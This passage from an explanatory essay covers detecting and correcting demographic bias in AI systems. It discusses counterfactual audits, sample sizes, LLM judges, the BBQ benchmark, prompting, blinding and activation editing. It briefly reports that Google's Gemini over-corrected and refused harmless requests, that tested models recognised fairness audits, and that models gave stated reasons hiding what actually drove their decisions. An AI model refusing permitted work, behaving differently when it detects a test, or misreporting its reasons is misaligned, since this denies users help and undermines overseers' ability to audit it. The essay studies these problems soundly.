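2. The system and its makers also correct a bias when somebody points it out. This deals with insults but does little for Maria, who would have to discover the gap before she could complain of it.
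3. They also look for the biases that earlier research gives them reason to expect, at least where a skewed answer could cost someone money, health or legal rights. The four premises support this version well, and a developer that ignores it is at fault in much the same way as the committee member of 2014.
4. The system also speaks up when a user's own prejudice is about to harm somebody else. The support here is weaker, because this is closer to a duty to help and because people may defer to the system too readily. A brief objection to Daniel's instruction is still easier to defend than silence.
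5. The system and its makers find and eliminate every bias in every conversation, including the user's. Nobody could meet this version, since the search has no natural end and removing one kind of unequal treatment can create another. It would also have the chatbot correcting the opinions of people who only wanted a recipe.

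## Detecting bias

A developer can spot insults by reading transcripts, but "ask for $120,000" looks fine until someone compares it with the figure the chatbot suggested to Greg. Much unequal treatment shows up only when answers are compared, so a person or model checking them one at a time will miss it.

The usual remedy is the counterfactual test, which gives a system the same request with only the person's group changed and compares the answers.

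### Running a counterfactual test

Suppose the careers website wants to know whether its chatbot encourages women to negotiate as often as men. The tester first chooses the trait, here sex, and the cues that will signal it. The choice of cue can determine the result. Tonneau and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and task, and in eight of them at least two cues for race led to clearly different conclusions about which group did better. A tester who relied on a single cue would have contradicted the result from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The researchers recommend using several cues that real users give off and reporting the result for each one separately.

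The tester then writes two versions of each request that differ only in the cue. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), for example, attaches different ages, genders and nationalities to otherwise identical requests for advice. Extra versions can serve as controls. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that sort emergency patients by urgency, changes a 59-year-old woman called Keisha to a man in one version and changes only her name in another, to Aaliyah, also a Black woman's name. The second version shows how much the answers vary when the name changes but the group stays the same.

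Each version needs several runs, because a model's answers vary. Testers often try to prevent this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to zero. *EQUITRIAGE* notes that answers are not fully repeatable even then. Miller (2024) argues against the practice in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because changing the temperature changes the model's behaviour. If users get answers at the normal setting, the test should use that setting too.

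The scorer should see the answers in random order, with names and pronouns removed. A scorer who knows an answer went to Maria might find "flexible hours" thoughtful, or look too hard for an insult. The tester should also set the scoring rule in advance. Here, an answer could count as favourable if it tells the person to ask for more than the first offer.

Finally, the tester compares the scores and checks that the cues carried no other information. Names can suggest social class as well as race, and dialect changes how simple a request sounds. In the prompts that Tonneau and colleagues used, the type of cue explained 45% of the variation in reading level. The requests can also differ between groups by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reworded the instructions for part of a hiring test, and the raw ratings then seemed to show a penalty of 0.32 for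 Black applicants. But that part of the test happened to pair Black names with weaker applications, and the penalty shrank to 0.01 when they compared ratings of the same applications.

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose the chatbot encourages 50% of men to negotiate but only 48% of women. Detecting that gap takes about 9,800 conversations per group:

n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.02² = 9,800

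- 0.02 is the gap. Because the formula squares it, a gap half as large would take four times as many conversations.
- 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no result when about half the results are yes (0.5 × 0.5).
- The 2 is there because the averages for men and women are both uncertain, and the two uncertainties add up.
- 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a test of a perfectly even-handed chatbot would raise a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test would catch a real two-point gap four times out of five.

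At two cents a request, the 19,600 conversations needed to test one question about one trait would cost $392. That is cheap, but many audits use far fewer conversations. By the same formula, an audit with 500 conversations per group can reliably detect only gaps of almost nine percentage points or more.

Pairing the requests reduces the number. A tester who compares the two versions of each request, rather than the two overall averages, needs roughly

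n = 7.84 × d / 0.02²

pairs, where d is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different verdicts. If the verdicts in a pair were unrelated, d would be 0.5 and the answer would again be 9,800. But some requests invite encouragement whoever sends them, so the verdicts usually agree. If they differ in only 10% of pairs, 1,960 pairs are enough, or 3,920 conversations. In about 118 of those pairs the chatbot would encourage only the man, and in about 78 only the woman. A standard method called McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference between those two counts.

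Pairing removes the variation between requests but not the randomness of the answers, which the tester can reduce by repeating each request and averaging the results. In Miller's worked example, which compares two models on 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this randomness is typically a larger source of error than the choice of questions, so repeating requests is often worthwhile.

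A thousand test pairs built from a dozen résumés contain much less information than a thousand separate résumés would. When Miller allowed for related questions in one reading test, the standard error, which measures how uncertain an estimate is, tripled. Many testers seem to skip such adjustments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time will raise them about 33% of the time.

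### False alarms

A model's general sensitivity to wording can also look like bias in a test. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. They also revisited an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. When they used paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold.

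The comparison with paraphrases can miss bias if it counts only how often answers change. Suppose a paraphrase flips 5% of verdicts in each direction, while changing a man to a woman flips 6% against her and 4% in her favour. Both edits change 10% of verdicts, but only the change of sex leaves women worse off. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure direction, and with that measure they found a small but clear gender bias in how models classify people's occupations from short biographies. Maria's complaint is also about direction, so a tester who found equal flip rates would still have to check who gained and who lost.

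Testing for many biases produces false alarms. A tester who makes 36 comparisons at the 5% significance level should expect nearly two to look significant by chance, even if the system is unbiased. The standard correction is to require stronger evidence for each comparison, but testers then miss some small, real biases.

### When a test finds nothing

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking them to judge applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. A candidate's place on the list mattered at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

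This fits other evidence that names have less effect than they did in earlier audits. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier audit with 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names. But a test that finds no bias rules out only the biases it could have detected. To find that limit, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. Their method reliably detected the larger ones but not those as small as the effects in dispute. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty of the size an earlier benchmark had reported, but they could not do so in lending or triage.

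The models also recognised the more obvious tests. When shown four identical applications side by side, with names associated with different races, they ranked them equal every time. When asked in an open question what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They were not necessarily hiding a preference, since they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby. Because constant ties gave no usable rankings, the researchers varied the quality of the applications. This also disguised the purpose of the test, which the models then volunteered only 2% of the time. Testing conversational systems is easier, because Greg's and Maria's messages can go into separate conversations, where neither looks like a test.

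### What a model can detect in itself

A model that could notice its own bias could catch a skewed answer before anyone read it. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, introduced a way to test this ability, which they called self-diagnosis. They showed a model a piece of text, asked whether it contained, for example, a threat or hateful language about someone's identity, and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". They tested six attributes, using 20,000 sentences written by GPT-2 models for each. The smallest model did no better than chance, GPT2-XL was right 72.7% of the time on average, and the largest T5 model was right 87.3% of the time. They judged the answers against labels from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector that also makes mistakes.

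Those results were encouraging for detecting insults, but the method checks only one text at a time. The advice "ask for $120,000" contains nothing hateful, so the method can miss bias that shows only when the advice is compared with what other people were told.

A second draft under Greg's name would reveal a gross difference, such as bookkeeping certificates in place of finance jobs, but salary figures vary from draft to draft. If their standard deviation is $8,000, the model would need about 28 drafts under each name to detect a $6,000 gap reliably, by the same formula as before with the variance of the figures in place of 0.25. A developer could reasonably generate that many when testing a product in advance, but doing so in every conversation would be wasteful.

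### Stated reasons and actual influences

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If bias showed up in that reasoning, a developer could search for it without any comparison.

In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased reasoning accompanies biased answers in five small open models, across 11 kinds of bias. The two tended to occur together, but the correlation stayed below 0.6 in every case, where 1 would be a perfect match. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. The true link could be stronger, because the measurements were crude. The team counted every wrong answer as biased, even if it had nothing to do with a stereotype, and used another language model to classify reasoning as biased or not.

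Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, avoided part of this problem by changing the input and checking whether the decision changed. In their automated method, one model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might affect a decision, from gender to the formality of the writing. A model then writes versions of each application with and without each feature. A feature counts as a hidden bias if it significantly shifts the tested model's decisions but the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

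Researchers tested seven models from 2025 for bias in decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. Where the decision changed with the applicant's religion, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications, it rejected one applicant because of their debt-to-income ratio but decided that good credit outweighed the same ratio for the other. Either explanation would have seemed sensible to someone who read it alone.

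The method also found influences that demographic audits seldom test. Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Gemma 3 models approved loans 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points more often when the applicant seemed proficient in English. This may or may not be bias in the narrow sense, depending on whether English proficiency is relevant to repaying a loan. Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgement to the method's user.

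Researchers tested the method by giving Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and identified the direction of all 34 correctly. Some of the biases it reports in ordinary models may not be real, however. A filter removed 42% of the proposed features because the rewritten applications had also changed in other ways, and it probably missed some flawed ones.

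In one study of interview decisions, all the hidden gender biases found in six of the models favoured women, and all the racial ones favoured minorities. Born and colleagues, however, found that models giving salary advice suggested higher figures for men. The two studies can both be right, since choosing whom to interview and advising on salary are different tasks. A developer that tested only interview decisions might conclude that its model slightly favours women and never learn that it advises them to ask for less money than men.

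A model that mentions a trait may still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes counted the feature in the applicant's favour and sometimes called it irrelevant. The method excludes biases that a model states, so it found few hidden biases in Grok, but Grok could still have been openly treating people unequally.

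Researchers can also look for bias in a model's internal activity. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models descriptions of a person built from 12 traits, such as height (tall or short) and religion (Christian or Muslim). They measured how pleasant or unpleasant the model's internal representation of the word "person" had become, using a scale built from 50 pleasant and unpleasant words. They asked the model to make sure its understanding was unbiased, then measured again.

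The overall spread in pleasantness fell by 73% to 88%, depending on the model, but the gap between particular opposing groups narrowed in only 53% of cases for Llama 3.1 and 69.5% for Qwen2.5. Part of this may be an artefact. The researchers divided each gap by the overall spread, so a gap that shrank more slowly than the spread would appear to grow. But the models' outward answers were also uneven. After reflecting, Llama 3 switched to "cannot be evaluated" for 86.5% of the prompts about heterosexual people and only 48.1% of those about homosexual people. A request to check for bias can therefore work better for one group than for another, and a developer who looked only at the average would miss the difference.

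### When the judge is also a model

Counterfactual tests produce thousands of answers, which are slow and expensive for people to score, so testers often use another language model as the judge. These AI judges may share the biases they are supposed to detect. If the judge also associates women with flexible hours, it may not flag Maria's advice as biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including gender and race, and found that even strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were still highly susceptible to several of them. In OpenAI's study of user names, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed well with people's on gender but poorly on race.

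AI judges can also report bias where there is none. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four AI judges whether each of 3,822 short responses to questions, such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina, blamed one of the two or neither. The researchers then added typos and slang, removed punctuation, and asked again. At realistic levels of noise, verdicts changed from neutral to biased up to 120 times as often as the reverse. With all three kinds of noise combined, Llama-3.1-8B changed 12.3% of its verdicts and GPT-5.4 changed 2.1%.

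Ryu and colleagues counted any verdict that picked a side as biased, without checking whether it matched a stereotype. Still, the problem could distort an audit of conversations. If a chatbot copies its users' informal style, or the judge reads the users' messages, conversations with people who make more spelling mistakes may look more biased than they are.

Hiding the person's group from the judge does much to prevent biased scoring. If a judge misreads one answer in ten at random, without knowing whether it went to a man or a woman, the measured gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, and the tester can compensate by using about 15,300 conversations per group instead of 9,800. But a judge that knows the group and is two points more lenient about advice to women could cancel the gap, and adding more conversations would not correct the error. The tester can check for this by having people score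 a sample of the same answers and comparing their verdicts with the judge's for each group.

### Benchmarks that are too easy to pass

Developers also rely on ready-made tests, and one of the best known is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Anthropic has used it as one of two bias evaluations in a system card, a document describing how a company tested a model. BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions. A typical one might describe an older and a younger employee learning new till software and ask who struggled. If the story does not include that information, the right answer is "unknown". In a second version, the story includes the answer, and the model should give it even if it goes against the stereotype.

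The bias score for the second kind of question is

2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is supposed to mean no bias. For questions where the right answer is "unknown", testers multiply this score by the model's error rate. Both formulas can make a model look better than it is. A model that picks people at random scores about 0 because half of its picks match the stereotype. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) warns of such "vacuous neutrality" in small models. A model that gets 98% of the "unknown" questions right can't score above 0.02 on them, even if all its mistakes follow a stereotype. Testers should report accuracy beside the bias score.

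High scores have also become less informative. Work on difference awareness found that a model can score almost perfectly on older fairness tests and still do much worse where group differences matter. BBQ's questions have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them and learned that "unknown" is the safe answer. That habit may not carry over to ordinary writing. Ryu and colleagues cite research showing that a model can appear unbiased on multiple-choice questions and still write biased text.

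Testers usually send benchmark questions through the interface that programmers use, without the hidden instructions and memory that a finished product may add. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), which includes BBQ among its tests, concludes that these scores are an unreliable guide to the chatbot people use. BBQ also tests how a model answers questions about characters in a story, not how it treats the person asking. A model could answer every question correctly and still tell Maria to ask for $120,000.

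## Correcting bias once it is found

Suppose the developer of the salary adviser compares thousands of paired requests and confirms that women get lower figures than men. It can correct an answer before anyone reads it, or change the model so that later answers don't differ by gender. Neither helps Maria, who has already accepted $120,000. Correcting an answer, correcting the model and dealing with the consequences for a person are separate tasks, and a company can finish one without starting the others.

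### Telling the model to avoid bias

The easiest way to correct a model's bias is to ask it in the prompt to avoid bias. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this on Anthropic's models. They asked questions from the BBQ bias benchmark alone, with a request for an unbiased answer, and with that request plus an instruction to think first about how to avoid stereotypes. In the largest model, the request and instruction together cut the bias score by 84%. The researchers had not told the model what "bias" meant or how they would measure it, so it must have relied on what it had learned from human writing.

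A second test asked whether to admit a student to a law school course. Without any instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white student. With the instruction and the reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student. With the instruction alone, it treated the two students equally after about 600 steps of preference training and favoured the Black student with further training.

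In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés under different names and asked whether to interview the candidate. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. Added to a plain prompt, these instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

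The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as an employer might. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap in Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All four models favoured Black candidates. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The phrases about diversity in Meta's text don't seem to explain the direction of the gaps, which stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted them.

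An instruction that works in the developer's tests can stop working when an operator adds a few paragraphs of its own to the prompt. A careers website, for example, would have to test its finished prompt and retest it after every change.

### Hiding the trait and asking again

A model told to ignore a person's name still has the name in its prompt. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured how well models can act as though they had not seen such a detail. They wrote 65 scenarios involving yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and varied the person's race and sex to make 520 versions. They also wrote a blind version of each scenario that left out both traits and called the person "they".

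The blind version shows what the model would have decided without the information. Christian and Mazor recorded how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" in logits, a scale on which one extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. They then measured how far each answer lay from the blind one:

| What the model was asked to do | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 1.34 | 3.85 |
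| Not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Estimate its answer if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every request moved the answers further from the blind ones. The requests mostly narrowed the gaps between groups, and the rewritten version removed the significant gaps, but they also pushed everyone's answers up or down. Some of these shifts would not change a decision, because a model that is almost sure of "yes" can move a long way and still answer yes. Others reversed a preference. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits, but when asked what it would have said without knowing the person's sex or race, it leaned against them by 1.95.

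The rewritten version probably failed because the original was still in the conversation. Christian and Mazor therefore gave the models a tool for sending a request to a fresh copy of themselves with no other context. If the request leaves out race and sex, neither can affect the copy's answer. When they supplied a properly blind answer, both models usually adopted it, and the significant differences between groups disappeared.

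The models were not as good at doing the blinding themselves. They used the tool in at most 35% of cases, and when GPT-4.1 used it after being told to ignore race and gender, a third of its requests still contained a "he" or "she". A developer should therefore build blinding into the product. The product would send Maria's question, without her name, to a fresh copy of the model, which would require a second call and a slightly longer wait.

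Blinding works for Maria because her name is easy to remove and has no bearing on her salary. It would do little for Irena, whose English shows in every sentence, and hiding a patient's sex would be dangerous when it affects the dose.

### Further training

Changing the model would save the developer from checking every answer. In OpenAI's study of user names, preference training had already made harmful stereotypes several times rarer. The results for hiring are less encouraging. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's sex, race and disability. The models that had received further training chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

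The researchers compared ten models before and after that training to find the source of these biases. The training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large. Part of the increase may be because the models became more responsive to applications in general. Before the training, they barely responded to anything in an application, and afterwards they also gave three to four times as much weight to qualifications. But greater responsiveness can't explain why disabled candidates lost ground while the other two groups gained.

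The training data may explain this. Olmo 3 is the only model family in the study whose training data are fully public. In the safety portion of that data, texts arguing for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disabled people than for women or men, and 40% rarer than for racial groups. Retraining a model on balanced data would be a stronger test of this explanation. Meanwhile, a developer who trains against one bias should measure the others again afterwards, including those the training did not cover.

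### Editing the model's representation of a trait

Karvonen and Marks also tried a correction that works inside the model. As a model reads, each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts that differ only in the person's sex, and average the activations for men and for women.
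2. Take the direction that leads from one average to the other, after rescaling it so that a few large numbers don't dominate. Call it *u*, with a length of one.
3. Find the point halfway between the two averages along that direction. Call it *b*.
4. Whenever the model runs, move each activation *v* to that halfway point along *u* and leave the rest of it alone.

As a formula, the last step is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

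where v·u is the activation's position along the direction. If texts about men average 5 on this line and texts about women average 1, the edit puts every activation at 3. The same procedure with Black and white names handles race.

In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to under one percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all cases, including prompts where instructions had failed. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Karvonen and Marks had found the direction using different material, invented scenarios that stated race or implied it through names. On a standard test of general knowledge, three models lost about one point or less, and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7 points.

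This is the most reliable of the methods for the task they tested, a yes-or-no decision about Black and white, male and female candidates. Nobody has shown that it would remove bias from a paragraph of salary advice. It also requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has but a careers website that rents the model usually doesn't. A permanent edit could also blur a distinction that matters for medical questions, so the developer would have to decide when to apply it.

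### Noticing a bias without correcting it

In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that recognises a stereotype halfway through its reasoning will change course. They used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They made each model begin with a biased line of reasoning, for example that chief executives need to be dominant and so the male candidate has the edge, and let it continue.

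That one line lowered accuracy in every model, by up to 11.6 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs, a test built from stereotyping sentences and their opposites. In 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, the model then wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But", which the researchers took as a sign that it had noticed. Even in these cases, it usually reached the biased conclusion.

Such words are a crude measure of whether a model has noticed its bias, because "but" can introduce either a doubt about a stereotype or another reason to believe it. Models may therefore notice bias less often than these figures suggest. Their failure to recover is easier to explain, since the biased line becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and the human writing it learned from more often follows a confident claim with support than with a retraction.

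The problem also arises when nobody has deliberately introduced the bias. On 1,000 ordinary BBQ questions, Qwen3-8B made 89 errors, about 26 of which involved reasoning that relied on a stereotype.

Asking the models to review their finished answers made the results worse. Across eight tests, six of fairness and two of general reasoning, Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 77.5 to 64.0 when it had to check and revise its answers. Nearly half of that loss came from a test on toxic comments, where its score fell from 72.4 to 20.6. The model may have treated the request as evidence that its answer was wrong. If so, a chatbot that had given Maria a fair figure might change it when asked to check for bias.

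Feng and colleagues propose a remedy in three stages of training:

- The model learns from 10,000 BBQ questions, with explanations written by GPT-4o, both to answer fairly and to turn a biased answer into a fair one.
- It then sees pieces of reasoning that start the same way and continue either fairly or unfairly, and learns to prefer the fair continuation. This leaves the sound part of the reasoning intact. An extra term in the training objective penalises uneven progress, so that the model can't do well by improving only on easy cases.
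- Finally, it revises its own answers to 5,000 questions without an answer key. The researchers keep its last revision as training material only if the last three versions agree.

Qwen3-8B's average rose to 81.7 after this training, and asking for a review now raised it slightly, to 82.1. On the 1,000 BBQ questions, errors fell from 89 to 26, of which about 6 involved stereotyped reasoning. The BBQ result overstates the method's benefit, because the training used questions from the same benchmark. On CrowS-Pairs, which the training did not use, the gain was smaller, from 68.8 to 72.2 with a review.

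A control experiment suggests that teaching a model to give fair answers doesn't teach it to repair unfair ones. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same fair answers but left out the examples of revision. It averaged 78.3 when it answered directly and 44.2 when asked to revise. The copy trained with those examples scored 80.6 and 80.9, respectively.

Open retractions were still uncommon. After the first stage, the model explicitly revised a planted biased line in 33.6% of BBQ questions, although it answered 96.1% of them correctly. Most of its responses therefore reached the right answer without explicitly correcting the biased line.

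In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied models that correct bias without diagnosing it correctly. They asked small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to answer questions from the BBQ bias benchmark without stereotyping, and separately asked them whether a text stereotyped a particular group. Where a model had corrected itself successfully, its diagnosis was right 66.6% of the time for gender, 64.9% for age and 63.2% for nationality. Because the diagnosis was a yes-or-no question, guessing at random would have been right half the time.

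In their training experiments, the models seem to have learned which kind of answer to pick without learning why. When the researchers removed statements that a stereotype was present from the training text, the models nearly always corrected themselves better. When they removed the description of what to do, such as treating men and women equally, the models did much worse. Training aimed at both skills often improved one and worsened the other.

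Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I Can Debias*, studied how three open models make such corrections. They searched for small groups of parameters, which they call neurons, that responded differently when the model avoided a stereotype than when it failed to. These made up less than 2% of each model. Switching them off raised the rate of biased answers above 95%, while switching off a random set of the same size had a much smaller effect. Further training of those neurons alone made the models fairer and preserved their general abilities.

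"Can't answer" was the right answer to every question in the switching-off test, so the neurons may partly control whether a model says it doesn't know, which is broader than resisting a stereotype. Either way, the finding fits Liu and colleagues' view that a correction mechanism can run without an accurate account of what was wrong.

A model can also have the fair answer and not use it. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 disputes between a user and someone else, along with the verdict of a copy that had not been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed that verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not. A model's remarks about its own bias are poor evidence either way, so developers have to compare its answers before and after a correction.

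### When the correction goes too far

Ganguli and colleagues' law school result is an early case of over-correction, where a correction causes a new error or a bias in the opposite direction. The best-known case is Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, Google switched off Gemini's ability to create images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Gemini's images, including ones of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, had caused outrage, and it had appeared to refuse to depict white people (Gizmodo, 2024).

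Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a user who asked for football players would not get only one ethnicity. That was a reasonable aim, given how often Stable Diffusion had shown financial managers as white men. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as a specific historical setting or "a white veterinarian with a dog". The model also became more cautious than Google had intended and refused harmless requests. Google had corrected a stereotype without giving the model enough difference awareness to limit the correction to requests where it was appropriate.

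*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black ones, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points found in an experiment with real American employers. None of the later models significantly favoured white candidates, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80.

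The study included only one model from 2023, so it can't show that models of that generation generally favoured white candidates. Comparing models before and after training gives better evidence that developers' own methods produced the newer preference. That preference need not be permanent, since GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender.

The wording around a decision can also reverse which group a model favors. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), most models scored non-white candidates above white ones when the wording was inclusive, by up to 2.03 points for Gemma 3. When the wording hinted at exclusion, Mistral scored non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones.

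A preference for historically disadvantaged groups is unjustified unequal treatment, whoever benefits, if the applications are identical and nobody has asked for wider recruitment. An employer may have a lawful reason to recruit more widely. Some people regard the preference as a remedy, and companies have come under political pressure from both sides over this, but it does not make up for bias elsewhere. If a woman gets an interview because of her name and then asks for too low a salary because of it, she has been affected by two biases, and her low salary does not help the man who lost the interview.

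### Telling correction from over-correction

A developer who looks only at the gap between groups can mistake a bad correction for a good one. It needs a reference answer as well. Where the trait is irrelevant, the blind answer can serve. Suppose the salary adviser suggests an average of $125,000 for Maria and Greg's qualifications when it has no clue to the person's sex:

| | Maria | Greg | Result |
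|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | $120,000 | $126,000 | Biased against Maria |
| Correction A | $125,000 | $125,000 | Corrected |
| Correction B | $130,000 | $124,000 | Biased against Greg |
| Correction C | $115,000 | $115,000 | Equal, but too low for both |
| Correction D | No figure | No figure | Equal, but useless |

Corrections A, C and D all close the gap, but only A helps anyone. The instructions that Christian and Mazor tested were partly like C, because they narrowed most gaps while moving answers away from the blind answers.

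A model's salary estimate can be wrong even when the prompt leaves out the person's sex. The model may answer as if an accountant were a man, and its salary figures may be out of date, so the developer should also compare these blind estimates with wage data.

When a trait affects the right answer, the standard for correcting bias has to come from the facts. A correction that gives women the men's dose of a sleeping drug has gone too far, even if it looks equal. Zhang and colleagues check for over-correction with the BBQ questions whose story contains the answer, because a model that still answers "can't tell" has learned to avoid the subject.

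### What companies owe the people already affected

If the software catches a skewed figure before Maria reads it, the software can replace it. Once she has read the figure, she needs to know that it was wrong, because she may be acting on it.

Telling a person about the bias is necessary but may not undo its effect. In the two experiments reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public questions with an AI assistant that suggested biased wording. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's, and most of them did not realise it. Neither warning them about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards made a difference. According to The Transmitter, most participants had found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

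People could hold on to a salary figure the way they hold on to an opinion on the death penalty. If the website tells Maria only that $120,000 was unreliable, she may still treat it as roughly right. The message should also give her a new figure, the reason for the change and something she can check, such as published pay for the same job in her city.

Google's response to the Gemini images shows that a company can acknowledge bias well without addressing this part. Raghavan apologised, explained the fault and promised extensive testing. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and announced changes to the company's structure, launch process and tests. These steps concerned the product and its future users. That may have been enough for someone who had asked for a picture of a Viking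 and could see what was wrong with it, but it would not be enough for Maria.

Redoing her answer is cheap. If the website still has her question, it can remove her name and other clues to her sex and give the question to a fresh copy of the corrected model. With figures that vary by $8,000 from draft to draft, the average of 28 such drafts would usually fall within about $3,000 of the model's true average. At two cents each, the drafts would cost 56 cents.

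The website can use the same procedure to find people who never complained. It can rerun every stored salary request blind and write to anyone whose original figure was well below the new one. It doesn't have to guess who is a woman, so it avoids much of the intrusion that makes auditing real users awkward. It will also write to some men whose figures were low by chance, and a better figure is as useful to them as it is to Maria.

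This only works for requests the website has kept and people it can contact. For the rest, it can publish a notice giving the dates, the kind of advice and the size of the error, so that people can judge whether it concerns them. It shouldn't start keeping every conversation indefinitely just so it can apologise later.

When a company does nothing, people can also go to court. Gao and colleagues describe a June 2026 ruling in which a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims to proceed against Workday, whose screening software many large employers use. The claims allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, and the court has yet to decide whether they are true. A class action lets a few people who suspect a pattern sue on behalf of many who do not know it affected them. But it is slow, and the job has usually been filled or the salary settled before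 the court reaches a verdict.

People who never used the system are the hardest to reach. If Daniel's chatbot had left the applicants aged 54 and 58 off his shortlist, they would have no account with the developer and no reason to suspect that software was involved. Only Daniel would have their names, so the developer would have to tell him that the shortlist was unsound. He would then have to reread the two applications or, if he had already filled the job, offer the applicants a fair chance at the next one.

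## How governments and international bodies have interpreted the duty

Whether the developer of Maria's salary adviser has a legal duty to look for a gap between men and women depends largely on where it sells the product and to whom. Governments and international bodies have turned the general idea behind Zeng's principles into rules that differ widely on who must act, what counts as bias and whether anyone has to search for it. All of them hold people and organisations responsible rather than the AI system.

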